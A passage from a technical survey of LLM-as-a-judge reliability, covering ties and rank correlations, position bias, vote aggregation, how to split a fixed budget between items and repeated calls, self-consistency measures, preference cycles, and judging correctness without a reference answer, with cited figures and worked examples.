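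| Judge | Spearman, with | Spearman, without | Kendall's tau, with | Kendall's tau, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 20 draws | 0.514 | 0.502 | 0.418 | 0.446 |
| GPT-3.5, token probabilities | 0.401 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.317 |

For GPT-4, probabilities improved one correlation and worsened the other. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in Kendall's tau to ties. This measure takes every pair of texts and checks whether the judge and the humans put them in the same order. In its common form, tau-b,

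τ = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

where C is the number of pairs in the same order, D the number in opposite orders, N the number of all pairs, and T₁ and T₂ the numbers of pairs that the judge and the humans tied. A pair that the judge ties adds nothing to the numerator and makes the denominator smaller. A judge can therefore raise its tau by tying the pairs it finds difficult.

For example, suppose people rank four summaries from worst to best and a judge scores them 3, 3, 4 and 4. Four of the six pairs are in the right order and two are tied, so tau is 4/√(4 × 6) = 0.82. Now suppose the judge's expected scores are 3.1, 3.2, 4.2 and 4.1. These break one tie correctly and one incorrectly, and tau falls to (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, even though the other four pairs are still in the right order.

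Spearman's correlation also falls in this example, from 0.89 to 0.80, so its small rise in the GPT-4 results suggests that the probabilities did add some information. An evaluator who compares the two kinds of score should report the share of tied pairs alongside the correlation.

A finer scale does not necessarily prevent ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of pairs were tied. It could often tell tied answers apart when it saw them side by side. On 3,662 pairs where its scores had tied but one answer was better, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time and reached an accuracy of 78.5%.

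### The mean, the most likely score and written reasoning

G-Eval's comparison covered only two judges. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, also found that the mean of a judge's score distribution consistently beat its most likely score.

They also found that written reasoning can narrow the distribution and often makes the scores worse. Because the verdict depends on which explanation z the judge happens to write, its overall probability for a score is an average over all possible explanations:

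p(s) = Σ p(z) × p(s | z)

Suppose 10% of a judge's explanations lead to a near-certain 3, 55% to a near-certain 4 and 35% to a near-certain 5. The expected score over many runs is 4.25, as in the earlier example. But in any one run, nearly all the probability is on a single score, so that run's mean and most likely score are almost the same.

Reasoning may still help when the evaluator can sample a judge repeatedly, even if a single reasoned reply performs poorly. Explanations improved both judges in the 2023 experiment, and *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that thinking models judged better than non-thinking ones. An evaluator with one call per item should test a direct score with token probabilities against a reasoned score, because the direct score takes less compute and may be better.

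### Combining before or after choosing

When a judge sees a pair of responses in both orders, the evaluator can pick a winner in each order and then combine the winners, or average the probabilities and then pick a winner. The two methods can give different results. Suppose a judge prefers X to Y with probability 0.90 when X comes first and 0.40 when X comes second. Under the first method, X and Y each win once, so they tie. Under the second, X has an average probability of 0.65 and wins.

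Choosing a winner in each order before combining the results discards the difference between a strong preference and a weak one. When the judge must choose a winner, this method and combining first can give different results only on pairs where the preferred answer changes with the order. Combining first therefore matters most for judges with a high flip rate.

With only two possible verdicts, X wins under averaging if its win probabilities in the two orders add up to more than 1. The Bradley–Terry model with an order effect gives the same winner because its quality estimate for X is positive under the same condition. An evaluator who only needs a winner for each pair can therefore average the probabilities without fitting a model.

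*TrustJudge* (2025) adds the probabilities from the two orders in this way, with a tie as a third possible verdict. It can also count a pair as a tie when the margin between the answers is below a chosen threshold. Without this tolerance, the rule would pick a winner even when the judge can hardly tell the answers apart, because the combined probabilities are almost never exactly equal. Its alternative method keeps the verdict from the order with the lower perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the model.

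The tie rule can also change the apparent effect of other settings. Suppose the same judge gives four verdicts, two in each order. At temperature 1, X wins the vote 55% of the time, Y wins 7%, and 38% of votes are two-to-two ties. At temperature 0, the judge always picks whichever answer comes first, so every vote is a tie. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 therefore reduces X's wins from 55% to zero if a tie counts as no answer, but only from 74% to 50% if a coin flip decides ties.

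*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a real judge, Qwen3.6-27B. Lowering the temperature produced more ties in votes balanced across the two orders. Deciding ties by coin flip instead of counting them as abstentions changed the estimated effect of the lower temperature on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points. Since a coin flip gets half of the ties right on average, the share of ties must have risen by about 20 percentage points.

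### Judges that always reason first

*SLMJury* (2026) reports that models that always reason before answering need random sampling to reason properly and cannot produce valid verdicts at temperature 0. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) points out that correction methods that rely on the probabilities of a single verdict token do not work for these judges. The usual substitute is to run the judge several times. The same paper proposes a simple classifier that estimates the judge's confidence from its internal activations in a single run. This takes less compute but requires access to those activations.

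Majority vote is the obvious way to combine repeated verdicts, and it works well if errors are independent. If a judge has a 70% chance of being right on every item, the majority of 11 independent votes will be right 92% of the time. But if the judge is always right on 70% of items and always wrong on the other 30%, the majority will be right on only 70% of items, regardless of the number of votes.

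Real judges seem closer to the second case. In *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025) examined groups of 11 verdicts from Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4. On most items, nearly all the verdicts were right or nearly all were wrong, and adding votes barely changed the error rate.

Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested a rule that uses the full vote count. They sampled half the verdicts in each order. If c₊, c₋ and c₀ are the votes for X, for Y and for a tie, and n is their total, the rule works as follows:

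1. Calculate the margin, s = ½ log((c₊ + 1)/(c₋ + 1)), and the evidence for a tie, t = log((c₀ + 1)/(n + 1)).
2. Make the probabilities of X, a tie and Y proportional to exp(βs), exp(η + γt) and exp(−βs). A small set of labeled items determines β, η and γ.
3. Choose the verdict with the lowest expected error, where confusing X with Y costs 2 and confusing either with a tie costs 1.

Majority vote gives the same result for 5 votes to 4 as for 9 to 0. With β and the tie weight both set to 1 for illustration, the new rule scores 5 to 4 as a tie and 9 to 0 as a win for X.

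The table shows some of the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first three tasks come from RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench.

| Task | Majority, 4 votes | Majority, 12 votes | Calibrated rule, 4 votes | Calibrated rule, 12 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 45.0% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 65.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Precise instructions | 55.6% | 53.0% | 57.2% | 60.5% |
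| Chinese–English translation | 51.5% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 60.7% |

Tripling the number of votes lowered the accuracy of majority vote on all six RewardBench 2 tasks, though by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on two of them, and raised it on both translation tasks. The calibrated rule improved on all eight. Part of its advantage comes from the labels, which majority vote does not use, but roughly 60 to 100 labeled items were enough for its performance to level off. The fitted values did not always transfer well between tasks.

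Fitting the rule to each judge and prompt matters because the number of tie votes can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. On 336 pairs of translations that people considered equal, Gemini 2.5 Flash called a tie 12.4%, 21.3% and 37.6% of the time under three similar prompts.

A tie option can still reduce position bias. On the same pairs, Gemini chose the first response 385 times and the second 287 times when it had to pick one. With a tie option, it chose the first 220 times and the second 199 times. Dadkhahi and colleagues report that bias fell from 14.5% to 3.1%, but their formula, which excludes ties, gives 5.0% for the second figure. Qwen3-Next-80B's bias also nearly disappeared, although it called only 32 ties in 672 verdicts. So few ties are unlikely to explain the drop, which may be due to chance.

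### More items or more calls

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to decide whether to judge more items or judge each item more often. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, provides the formula. An item's score varies for two reasons: items differ in their expected scores, with standard deviation σ_b, and calls on the same item differ from one another, with standard deviation σ_w. With n items and K independent calls on each, the standard error of the mean score is

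SE = √(σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nK))

The first term depends only on the number of items, and the second only on nK, the total number of calls. For a fixed number of calls, using more items therefore always reduces the error, as long as new items take no extra money or effort to obtain.

Suppose σ_b is 0.9 and σ_w is 0.62, the standard deviation from the expected-score example.

| Items | Calls per item | Total calls | Standard error |
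|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.049 |
| 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 0.043 |
| 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 0.041 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.011 |

Making twenty calls per item reduces the standard error less than doubling the number of items does, and it takes ten times as many calls. With 500 items, the standard error cannot fall below 0.9/√500 = 0.040, however many calls are made per item. Repeated calls on one item, like swapped verdicts, are not independent observations. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.011 instead of 0.041.

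New items usually do cost something, since someone has to write the question and a model has to answer it. If an item costs c times as much as a judge call, the best number of calls per item is

K = (σ_w/σ_b) × √c

With the values above and an item that costs ten times as much as a call, K is about 2.2, and two calls are enough to judge a pair in both orders. The formula treats calls as independent, but much of the position effect cancels when the two calls use opposite orders. The second order can therefore be worth more than a new item when the judge is strongly biased.

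Repeated judge calls help more when the evaluator compares two models on the same items. Items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation between items cancels in the difference, but the noise from separate judge calls does not. If the two models' expected scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference on 500 items falls from 0.043 with one call per answer to 0.020 with 20 calls.

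### Why temperature 0 is not a shortcut

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the variation between calls, but Miller advises against doing it just to reduce the error. Suppose a judge marks answers right or wrong, and its probability of saying "right" is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. The variance between items is 1/12 and the average variance between calls is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, probabilities above one half become 1 and the rest become 0. This eliminates the variance between calls but raises the variance between items to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. Using token probabilities, or averaging many calls per item at temperature 1, would reduce the total to nearly 1/12.

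A lower temperature can also shift the average. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the mean is 2/3 at temperature 1 and 3/4 at temperature 0.

Feng and colleagues found a related drawback to lowering the temperature when they tested Qwen3.6-27B with 48 wordings of the prompt. When the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0, the rate of disagreement between two identical calls fell from about 35% to less than 1%. But the judgments became more dependent on the evaluator's choice of wording, with the part of the variation that came from wording rising nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054.

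If a wording shifts all the scores in the same direction, adding items does not remove the shift. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore recommends using the budget for more items first and, when they run out, for different wordings instead of repeated samples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, this approach roughly halved the error at larger budgets compared with using one wording throughout.

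The same reasoning applies to a panel of judges, some of which are stricter than others. *CyclicJudge* (2026) rotates the judges across calls so that each handles an equal share. Their differences in strictness then cancel in the overall average, even if each item gets only one call, but any bias that all the judges share remains.

All these calculations are for an average over many items. An evaluator who needs a good score for every item, for example to choose the best of several answers, has to repeat calls, but not equally often for each item. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) estimates the variance of each item's scores as the calls come in and gives more calls to the items whose scores vary most. Suppose there are 1,000 calls for 100 items, of which 80 have a standard deviation of 0.2 and 20 noisy ones have a standard deviation of 1. With ten calls per item,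 the noisy items have a standard error of 0.32. Giving about 43 calls to each noisy item and one or two to each of the others reduces the largest standard error to between 0.15 and 0.20.

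## Measuring whether a judge agrees with itself

Like the swap test, several other checks need no human labels. An evaluator can send the judge the identical prompt again, check whether its scores agree with its direct comparisons of the same answers, or check whether its comparisons of several answers fit into one ranking.

### Running the same prompt again

Test-retest reliability is how well a judge agrees with itself when it receives the identical prompt again. Norman and colleagues measure it with Krippendorff's alpha, treating each run as a separate rater. They also report self-consistency, also called repetition stability, which doesn't correct for chance agreement. On MT-Bench, self-consistency averages 0.969, higher than the 0.944 average for alpha.

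| Judge | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Test-retest, JudgeBench | Flip rate, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.189 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.915 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.978 | 0.035 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0.041 |
| GLM-5 | 0.934 | 0.840 | 0.096 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.878 | 0.181 |
| Mean of 17 judges | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.099 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, but it also changed its verdict most often on MT-Bench when the order of the answers was swapped. Across all 17 judges, the more repeatable ones changed their verdicts slightly less often, but the rank correlation was only about 0.24. Test-retest reliability is therefore a weak predictor of how a judge will do on a swap test.

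Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at temperature 0 with caching off. If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, they advise checking that net position bias is below 0.10. That limit may be too loose, and a limit on the flip rate would be safer. Under forced choice, net bias cannot exceed half the flip rate, so a judge like Qwen could pass while reversing nearly one verdict in five.

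### Where the variation comes from

Scores differ because items differ in quality, but also because some judges are stricter than others, a judge may be unusually harsh on one item, and the same judge can score the same item differently on repeated calls. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much of the variance comes from each source.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied it to 12 judges that each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The August 2026 audit was pre-registered, meaning the hypotheses and analyses were fixed before data collection.

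| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay, within a topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge (overall strictness) | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge and topic together | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge and essay together | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeat | 1,877 | 7.8% |

These components predict how reliable the average of k repeats will be:

φ(k) = σ²(item) / (σ²(item) + σ²(repeat)/k)

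With the variances in the table, φ is 0.88 for one call and 0.94 for two. Solving for k gives the number of calls needed to reach a target:

k = φ/(1 − φ) × σ²(repeat)/σ²(item)

A target of 0.95 requires 2.6 calls, which rounds up to three. Sunkavalli set the target at 0.80 and calculated the number of calls from each judge's own repeat variance. Nine judges needed one call, and the other three, all Amazon Nova models, needed two.

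The result depends on the essays as well as the judges. Sunkavalli chose essays from across the range of human scores, which makes them easier to tell apart. If the essay variance were a quarter as large, φ(1) would fall from 0.88 to 0.65, and reaching 0.80 would take three calls.

A judge's agreement with itself also depends on the temperature, which was 0.7. That setting accounted for between 38% and 100% of each judge's repeat variance. At temperature 0, one judge gave identical scores every time, and six cheaper judges had a φ(1) between 0.90 and 1.00. Temperature hardly changed how strict the judges were, as the average score of every judge tested moved by at most 9 points.

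### What repetition leaves in place

The formula for φ(k) leaves out the judge's systematic error, which repeated calls don't remove. The repeat variance of 1,877 corresponds to a standard deviation of 43 points, which averaging three calls reduces to 25. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 189 points below the human reference on average, and more calls would not reduce that gap. Llama 3.3 70B, the most lenient judge, scored them 30 points above the reference.

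Subtracting a constant from each judge's scores would correct for its overall strictness, but not for the variation in the "judge and essay together" row, where one judge rates a particular essay higher or lower than the others do even after allowing for strictness.

Calling different judges can therefore help more than calling one judge repeatedly. If an evaluator wants a score that does not depend on which of these judges did the grading, the same variances give a reliability of about 0.62 for three calls to one judge and 0.81 for one call to each of three judges. This assumes that the 12 judges are a fair sample of the available ones.

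A smaller study had a similar result on a different task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how well aligned a model's sentence completions were, from 0 to 10. On 100 completions, three runs at temperature 0 had an intraclass correlation of 0.977, which is the share of variance that comes from differences between items, much like φ(1). But Haiku and GPT-4.1-mini agreed only at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.627, and their scores differed by 2.27 points on average. GPT-4.1-mini gave a 0 or a 10 to 81% of the completions, while Haiku did so for 39%. The judges also ranked the completions differently (rank correlation 0.60), so rescaling one judge's scores would not have removed the disagreement.

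A judge's scores can also change between runs because its provider replaces the model. In the essay audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the scores significantly. Rescoring 20 fixed essays under both versions would detect each of the four largest shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest, a 19-point shift between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, takes about 100 essays. This check needs a saved set of items but no human scores.

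Sunkavalli's main design used one wording of the rubric per language, so the table has no row for wording. In a separate check with a paraphrased rubric, the judges' order of strictness stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (Kendall's tau of 0.89) but changed much more on English essays (0.56).

### Separating the wording from the text

Item response theory comes from exam design, where it separates the ability of the students from the difficulty of the questions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to judges. Each wording of the judge's prompt plays the part of an exam question, and each text under evaluation plays the part of a student. Under their graded response model, the probability that wording p gives text j a score of at least k is

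P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ)))

Here θⱼ is the estimated quality of the text, which is the same for every wording. The threshold βₚₖ is the quality at which the probability of a score of k or more is 0.5, and αₚ describes how sharply the wording separates texts above the threshold from those below it. Suppose θ is 1.0, α is 2 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5. The text then gets at least a 4 with probability 0.73. If replacing a few words with synonyms raises the threshold to 1.0, the probability drops to 0.50. Under this model, the drop is due to the wording because θ stays the same.

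The first phase tests the judge without human ratings. It compares the original prompt with three slightly edited versions, which contain typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. Two numbers come out of it:

- **Prompt consistency (C_V)** starts from how much the estimated quality varies among texts that received the same score. The researchers calculate this for each of the four wordings, then divide the standard deviation of the four values by their mean. A judge passes at 0.10 or less.
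- **Marginal reliability (ρ)** is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by that variance plus the average estimation error. A judge passes at 0.70 or more.

The second phase compares the estimated qualities with those from human ratings. Choi and colleagues consider this comparison meaningful only for judges that pass the first phase.

None of the seven judges tested at temperature 0 passed on every criterion. On SummEval, 9 of the 28 combinations of judge and criterion passed, including three of GPT-4o's four. None passed when the task was to rate generated images.

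C_V and ρ seem to need different fixes. When GPT-4o rated how natural dialogue replies sounded, C_V was 0.28 and ρ was 0.57. More detailed instructions reduced C_V to 0.10, and adding step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 0.01. Replacing the three-point scale with a five-point one raised ρ to 0.95. These effects were less regular for other judges, and a C_V based on four values is a rough estimate.

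The task can cause a low ρ, although Choi and colleagues interpret it as a basic limitation of the judge. All seven judges had a ρ between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether a dialogue reply was understandable, a criterion with only two possible scores. When every judge has a low ρ on the same criterion, the scale or the texts are the more likely cause.

The quality estimate θ comes from the judge's own scores, so if all four wordings lead to the same mistaken score, the model counts the mistake as quality. A judge can pass the first phase despite such errors.

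### Scores that contradict direct comparisons

A judge may score one answer above another but prefer the lower-scored one when it compares them side by side. *TrustJudge* measures this kind of inconsistency with a conflict ratio, which is the share of pairs where the comparison favors the lower-scored answer, the scores differ but the comparison is a tie, or the scores are equal but the comparison has a winner. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, GPT-4o had conflicts on 28.0% of pairs and Llama-3.1-70B on 23.3%.

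Rounding alone can make a judge's scores conflict with its direct comparisons. Two answers with expected scores of 3.75 and 4.25 can both receive a 4, even though the second wins when the judge compares them.

To reduce conflicts between scores and direct comparisons, TrustJudge has the judge score on a 100-point scale and takes the expected score. This lowered the conflict ratio to 22.6% for GPT-4o and 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B. Part of the reduction is automatic, because finer scores are rarely equal, and equal scores conflict with any direct comparison that picks a winner. But every tie in a direct comparison now conflicts with scores that differ by a fraction of a point. An evaluator learns more by counting outright reversals separately from conflicts that involve a tie.

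Judges contradict themselves more often when the answers are similar. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test called SAGE from 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers, while in the hard set Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. GPT-5-Chat's scores matched its direct comparisons on 77.7% of the easy pairs and 41.5% of the hard ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 68.5% and 32.5%. Tied scores probably explain much of the drop, because similar answers can easily deserve the same whole-number score.

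### Comparisons that form a cycle

If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. Preferences that follow this rule are called transitive. If the judge prefers C to A instead, the three verdicts form a cycle, and no ranking fits all three.

A cycle can arise even if each comparison is reasonable. Suppose three answers rank A, B, C for accuracy, C, A, B for clarity, and B, C, A for conciseness. A judge that picks whichever answer is better on two of the three qualities will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Scoring each quality and adding the scores with fixed weights would prevent this, because each answer would have a single total.

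If a judge's preferences form a cycle, a leaderboard that compares every model with one baseline model can change its ranking when the baseline changes. Suppose A beats B on 60% of questions, B beats C on 60%, and C beats A on 60%, and the baseline counts as winning 50% against itself. With A as the baseline, the ranking from best to worst is C, A, B. With B as the baseline, it is A, B, C.

| Baseline | First | Second | Third |
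|---|---|---|---|
| A | C (60%) | A (50%) | B (40%) |
| B | A (60%) | B (50%) | C (40%) |
| C | B (60%) | C (50%) | A (40%) |

Each model comes first on one leaderboard and last on another. The overall win rates can form a cycle even if the judge never contradicts itself on any single question. This can happen if it ranks the models A, B, C on some questions, B, C, A on others and C, A, B on the rest.

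### The AlpacaEval study

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in a judge's preferences on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against GPT-4-Turbo. They used token probabilities, judged each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The table shows the share of questions on which the judge's preferences among three models were not transitive.

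| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Clear gap, then two similar models | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two similar models, then a clear gap | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to that rate even when the models clearly differed, which suggests that it could hardly tell the answers apart.

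Counting cycles doesn't measure how large an inconsistency is, so Xu and colleagues also measured how far a judge's preferences deviate from the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, the odds multiply, so if A beats B with probability 0.80 and B beats C with probability 0.70, A should beat C with probability 0.90. An observed probability of 0.60 forms no cycle, but it is far from the prediction. Their second measure predicts each of the three probabilities from the other two and averages the differences between the predicted and observed values, using a standard distance between probability distributions. The average was between 0.11 and 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

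Some cycles arise by chance when the answers are nearly tied. Suppose a judge's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but each verdict is a random draw. If the judge prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.60 each, single verdicts on the three pairs form a cycle 22% of the time, compared with 2% if those probabilities are 0.90. Using token probabilities instead of sampled verdicts removes most of this noise, but for similar answers the probabilities are close to one half, so a small position effect can still reverse the preference. A count of cycles is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how close the answers were.

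Averaging over questions removed most of these contradictions. Among 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair in both orders, and only rare ones when it judged each pair once in a random order. The rankings still changed with the baseline, for example between Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Opus.

Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, which compares every model with every other and uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into one strength score per model. This brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.950 to 0.964 and Kendall's tau from 0.821 to 0.863. The rise in tau means that, of the 190 pairs among 20 models, the number ordered differently from Chatbot Arena fell from 17 to 13.

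That is a small gain for ten times as many comparisons, 190 match-ups instead of 19. Xu and colleagues therefore also propose a way to add a model to an existing leaderboard with fewer match-ups. It compares the new model with models near its current estimated strength, much like a binary search, and needs about log₂ M match-ups for M models. A leaderboard of 20 needs five, and the results are nearly the same as those of a full round robin.

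A round robin averages the contradictions without resolving them. The three models in the example above would tie, which is a fairer summary than any of the three leaderboards.

### Ties that do not carry over

Ties can also keep a judge's verdicts from fitting a ranking. Suppose a judge calls a tie whenever two answers differ by less than half a point, and three answers have qualities of 4.0, 4.3 and 4.6. The first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first. TrustJudge counts this as a violation, although any judge that has limited precision and is allowed to call ties will produce it.

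Such violations made up most of the inconsistencies that TrustJudge found. Its baseline method records a tie whenever the two orders disagree, so a judge with strong position bias produces many ties, which lead to many violations. Adding the probabilities from both orders removes most of those ties. Among sets of four answers, the share with at least one violation fell from 11.7% to 2.8% for GPT-4o and from 7.2% to 1.9% for Llama-3.1-70B. Among sets of five, it fell from 24.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o and from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. The rates are higher for sets of five largely because a set of five contains ten triples, compared with four in a set of four, so results for different set sizes are not comparable.

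### The two SAGE measures

SAGE has each judge compare all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts. **Intra-pair instability** is the share of pairs for which the two orders give different results, which is the flip rate when one-sided ties count as flips. **Weak total order violation** is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change for them all to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

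| Judge | Instability, easy | Instability, hard | Violations, easy | Violations, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.098 | 0.331 | 1.49 | 5.18 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.160 | 0.460 | 2.49 | 7.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.41 | 8.87 |

According to the study's abstract, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are both inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the figure for GPT-5-Chat in the results is 0.436.

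On the hard set, nearly everything the second measure detects is a failure of the swap test. Each pair with mismatched verdicts needs at least one change, whatever the ranking, so the number of violations is at least 15 times the instability. For GPT-5-Chat, this minimum is 6.54, and the reported figure is 6.70. Across all 13 judges, the minimum accounts for about 89% or more of the violations. These figures don't prove that the judges' preferences were otherwise transitive, because each mismatched pair leaves some freedom to choose a ranking that fits.

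Feng and colleagues suspected that judges apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. To test this, they had judges write one rubric per question and use it for all 15 pairs. Instability fell by 16.1% and violations by 11.0%. Shifting standards seem to cause some of the inconsistency, but most of it remained with a fixed rubric.

The human comparison in the study is less informative. On 50 questions, 20 graduate students had an instability of 0.145 on the easy set and 0.332 on the hard one, which Feng and colleagues take as evidence that human judgments are not a reliable standard. But different students judged the two orders of each pair, so the human figures include disagreement between people, whereas each model's figure measures only its disagreement with itself.

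### Consistent error

When a judge gives two conflicting verdicts, at least one must be wrong, so inconsistency puts a lower limit on its errors. Feng and colleagues found that instability on the SAGE questions and error rates on RewardBench 2 had a rank correlation of 0.89 across the 13 models. These models differed widely in general ability, which probably helps explain the strong correlation.

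A perfectly consistent judge can still make any number of errors. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would repeat its verdicts, pass every swap test and rank any set of answers without a cycle. If it also scored answers by length, its scores would match its comparisons.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a less extreme case. Two small open-weight judges each scored 300 answers three times on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers and Qwen2.5-7B on 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human rating were only 0.275 and 0.340. The nine human raters agreed closely with one another, so noise in their ratings is unlikely to explain the low correlations. On nearly every run, Llama-3-8B also scored the answers too high, by 23 points on average.

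## Judging correctness without a reference answer

Without a reference answer, a judge can decide whether an answer is correct by solving the problem itself or by relying on how convincing the answer looks. An evaluator can't easily tell which it did, because the judge's explanation may read much the same either way.

### One wrong solution, two judges

Suppose the question is "A jacket costs $80 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" and the answer under evaluation is "The discount was 20%, so we add 20% back. 20% of 80 is 16, and 80 + 16 = 96. The jacket cost $96." The arithmetic is right and the layout is clear, but the answer adds back 20% of the sale price. The shop took 20% off the original price, so the jacket cost 80/0.8 = $100.

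A judge that can't solve this kind of problem has little basis for judging the answer. It confirms that 20% of 80 is 16 and that 80 + 16 is 96, and accepts the answer. Telling it to solve the problem first may not help, since it may also add 20% back to 80.

If a judge capable of solving the problem works it out independently, it calculates $100 and rejects the answer. If it instead follows the solution line by line, it finds each calculation correct and may accept an answer it would never have given.

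Sometimes a judge can test an answer without solving the problem. If an item costs $80 after a 20% discount and the answer gives its original price as $96, the judge can take 20% off $96. That leaves $76.80, not $80, so the answer is wrong. Judges can often test solutions to equations and computer programs this way, but they can rarely test medical advice like this.

### The 2023 mathematics experiment

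Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could be misled when judging answers to elementary mathematics questions it was able to solve. They gave it ten questions, each with answers from two weak chatbots, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, and had it compare each pair of answers in both orders. They counted a failure when GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

| Prompt | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pairwise prompt | 14 of 20 |
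| Solve the question first, then grade | 6 of 20 |
| Grade with a reference answer | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 wrote the reference answers itself in a separate call for each question, so it solved the problems in both of the last two rows. In the second row, though, it could already see the chatbots' answers, and in many cases it repeated the exact mistake it was supposed to catch. Solving the problem in a separate call prevents this copying.

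Ten questions are too few to show that the separate call is better than solving first, since the gap between 6 and 3 failures could come from two questions. The improvement over the ordinary prompt is much larger. But these results come from a single judge from 2023, and a model that reasons at length by default may solve the problem without being told to.

### Does the judge have to know the answer?

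*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges grade more accurately on questions they can answer themselves. Eleven judges first answered 100 questions from each of 21 tasks, then graded three other models' answers one at a time. The judges reasoned step by step in both stages.

The effect looks very large at first. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 90.8% on the questions it had answered correctly and 35.3% on those it had got wrong. Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.8% and 32.7%.

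These percentages are F1 scores, though, and F1 depends heavily on how many of the graded answers are correct. It combines precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, with recall, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge that accepts every answer has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share p of correct answers, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). That is 89% when 80% of the answers are correct and 33% when 20% are. Questions the judge gets wrong tend to be hard for other models too, so the mix of correct and incorrect answers could produce much of the gap even if the judge's knowledge made no difference. The smallest judge, Gemma 3 4B, scored highest on the questions it got wrong (54.9%), probably because these included easier questions that the other models had often answered correctly.

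Lin and colleagues recognised this problem and used a partial correlation to allow for it. Let G record whether the judge answers the question correctly, J whether its verdict is right, and A whether the answer it grades is correct. The correlation between G and J with A held fixed is

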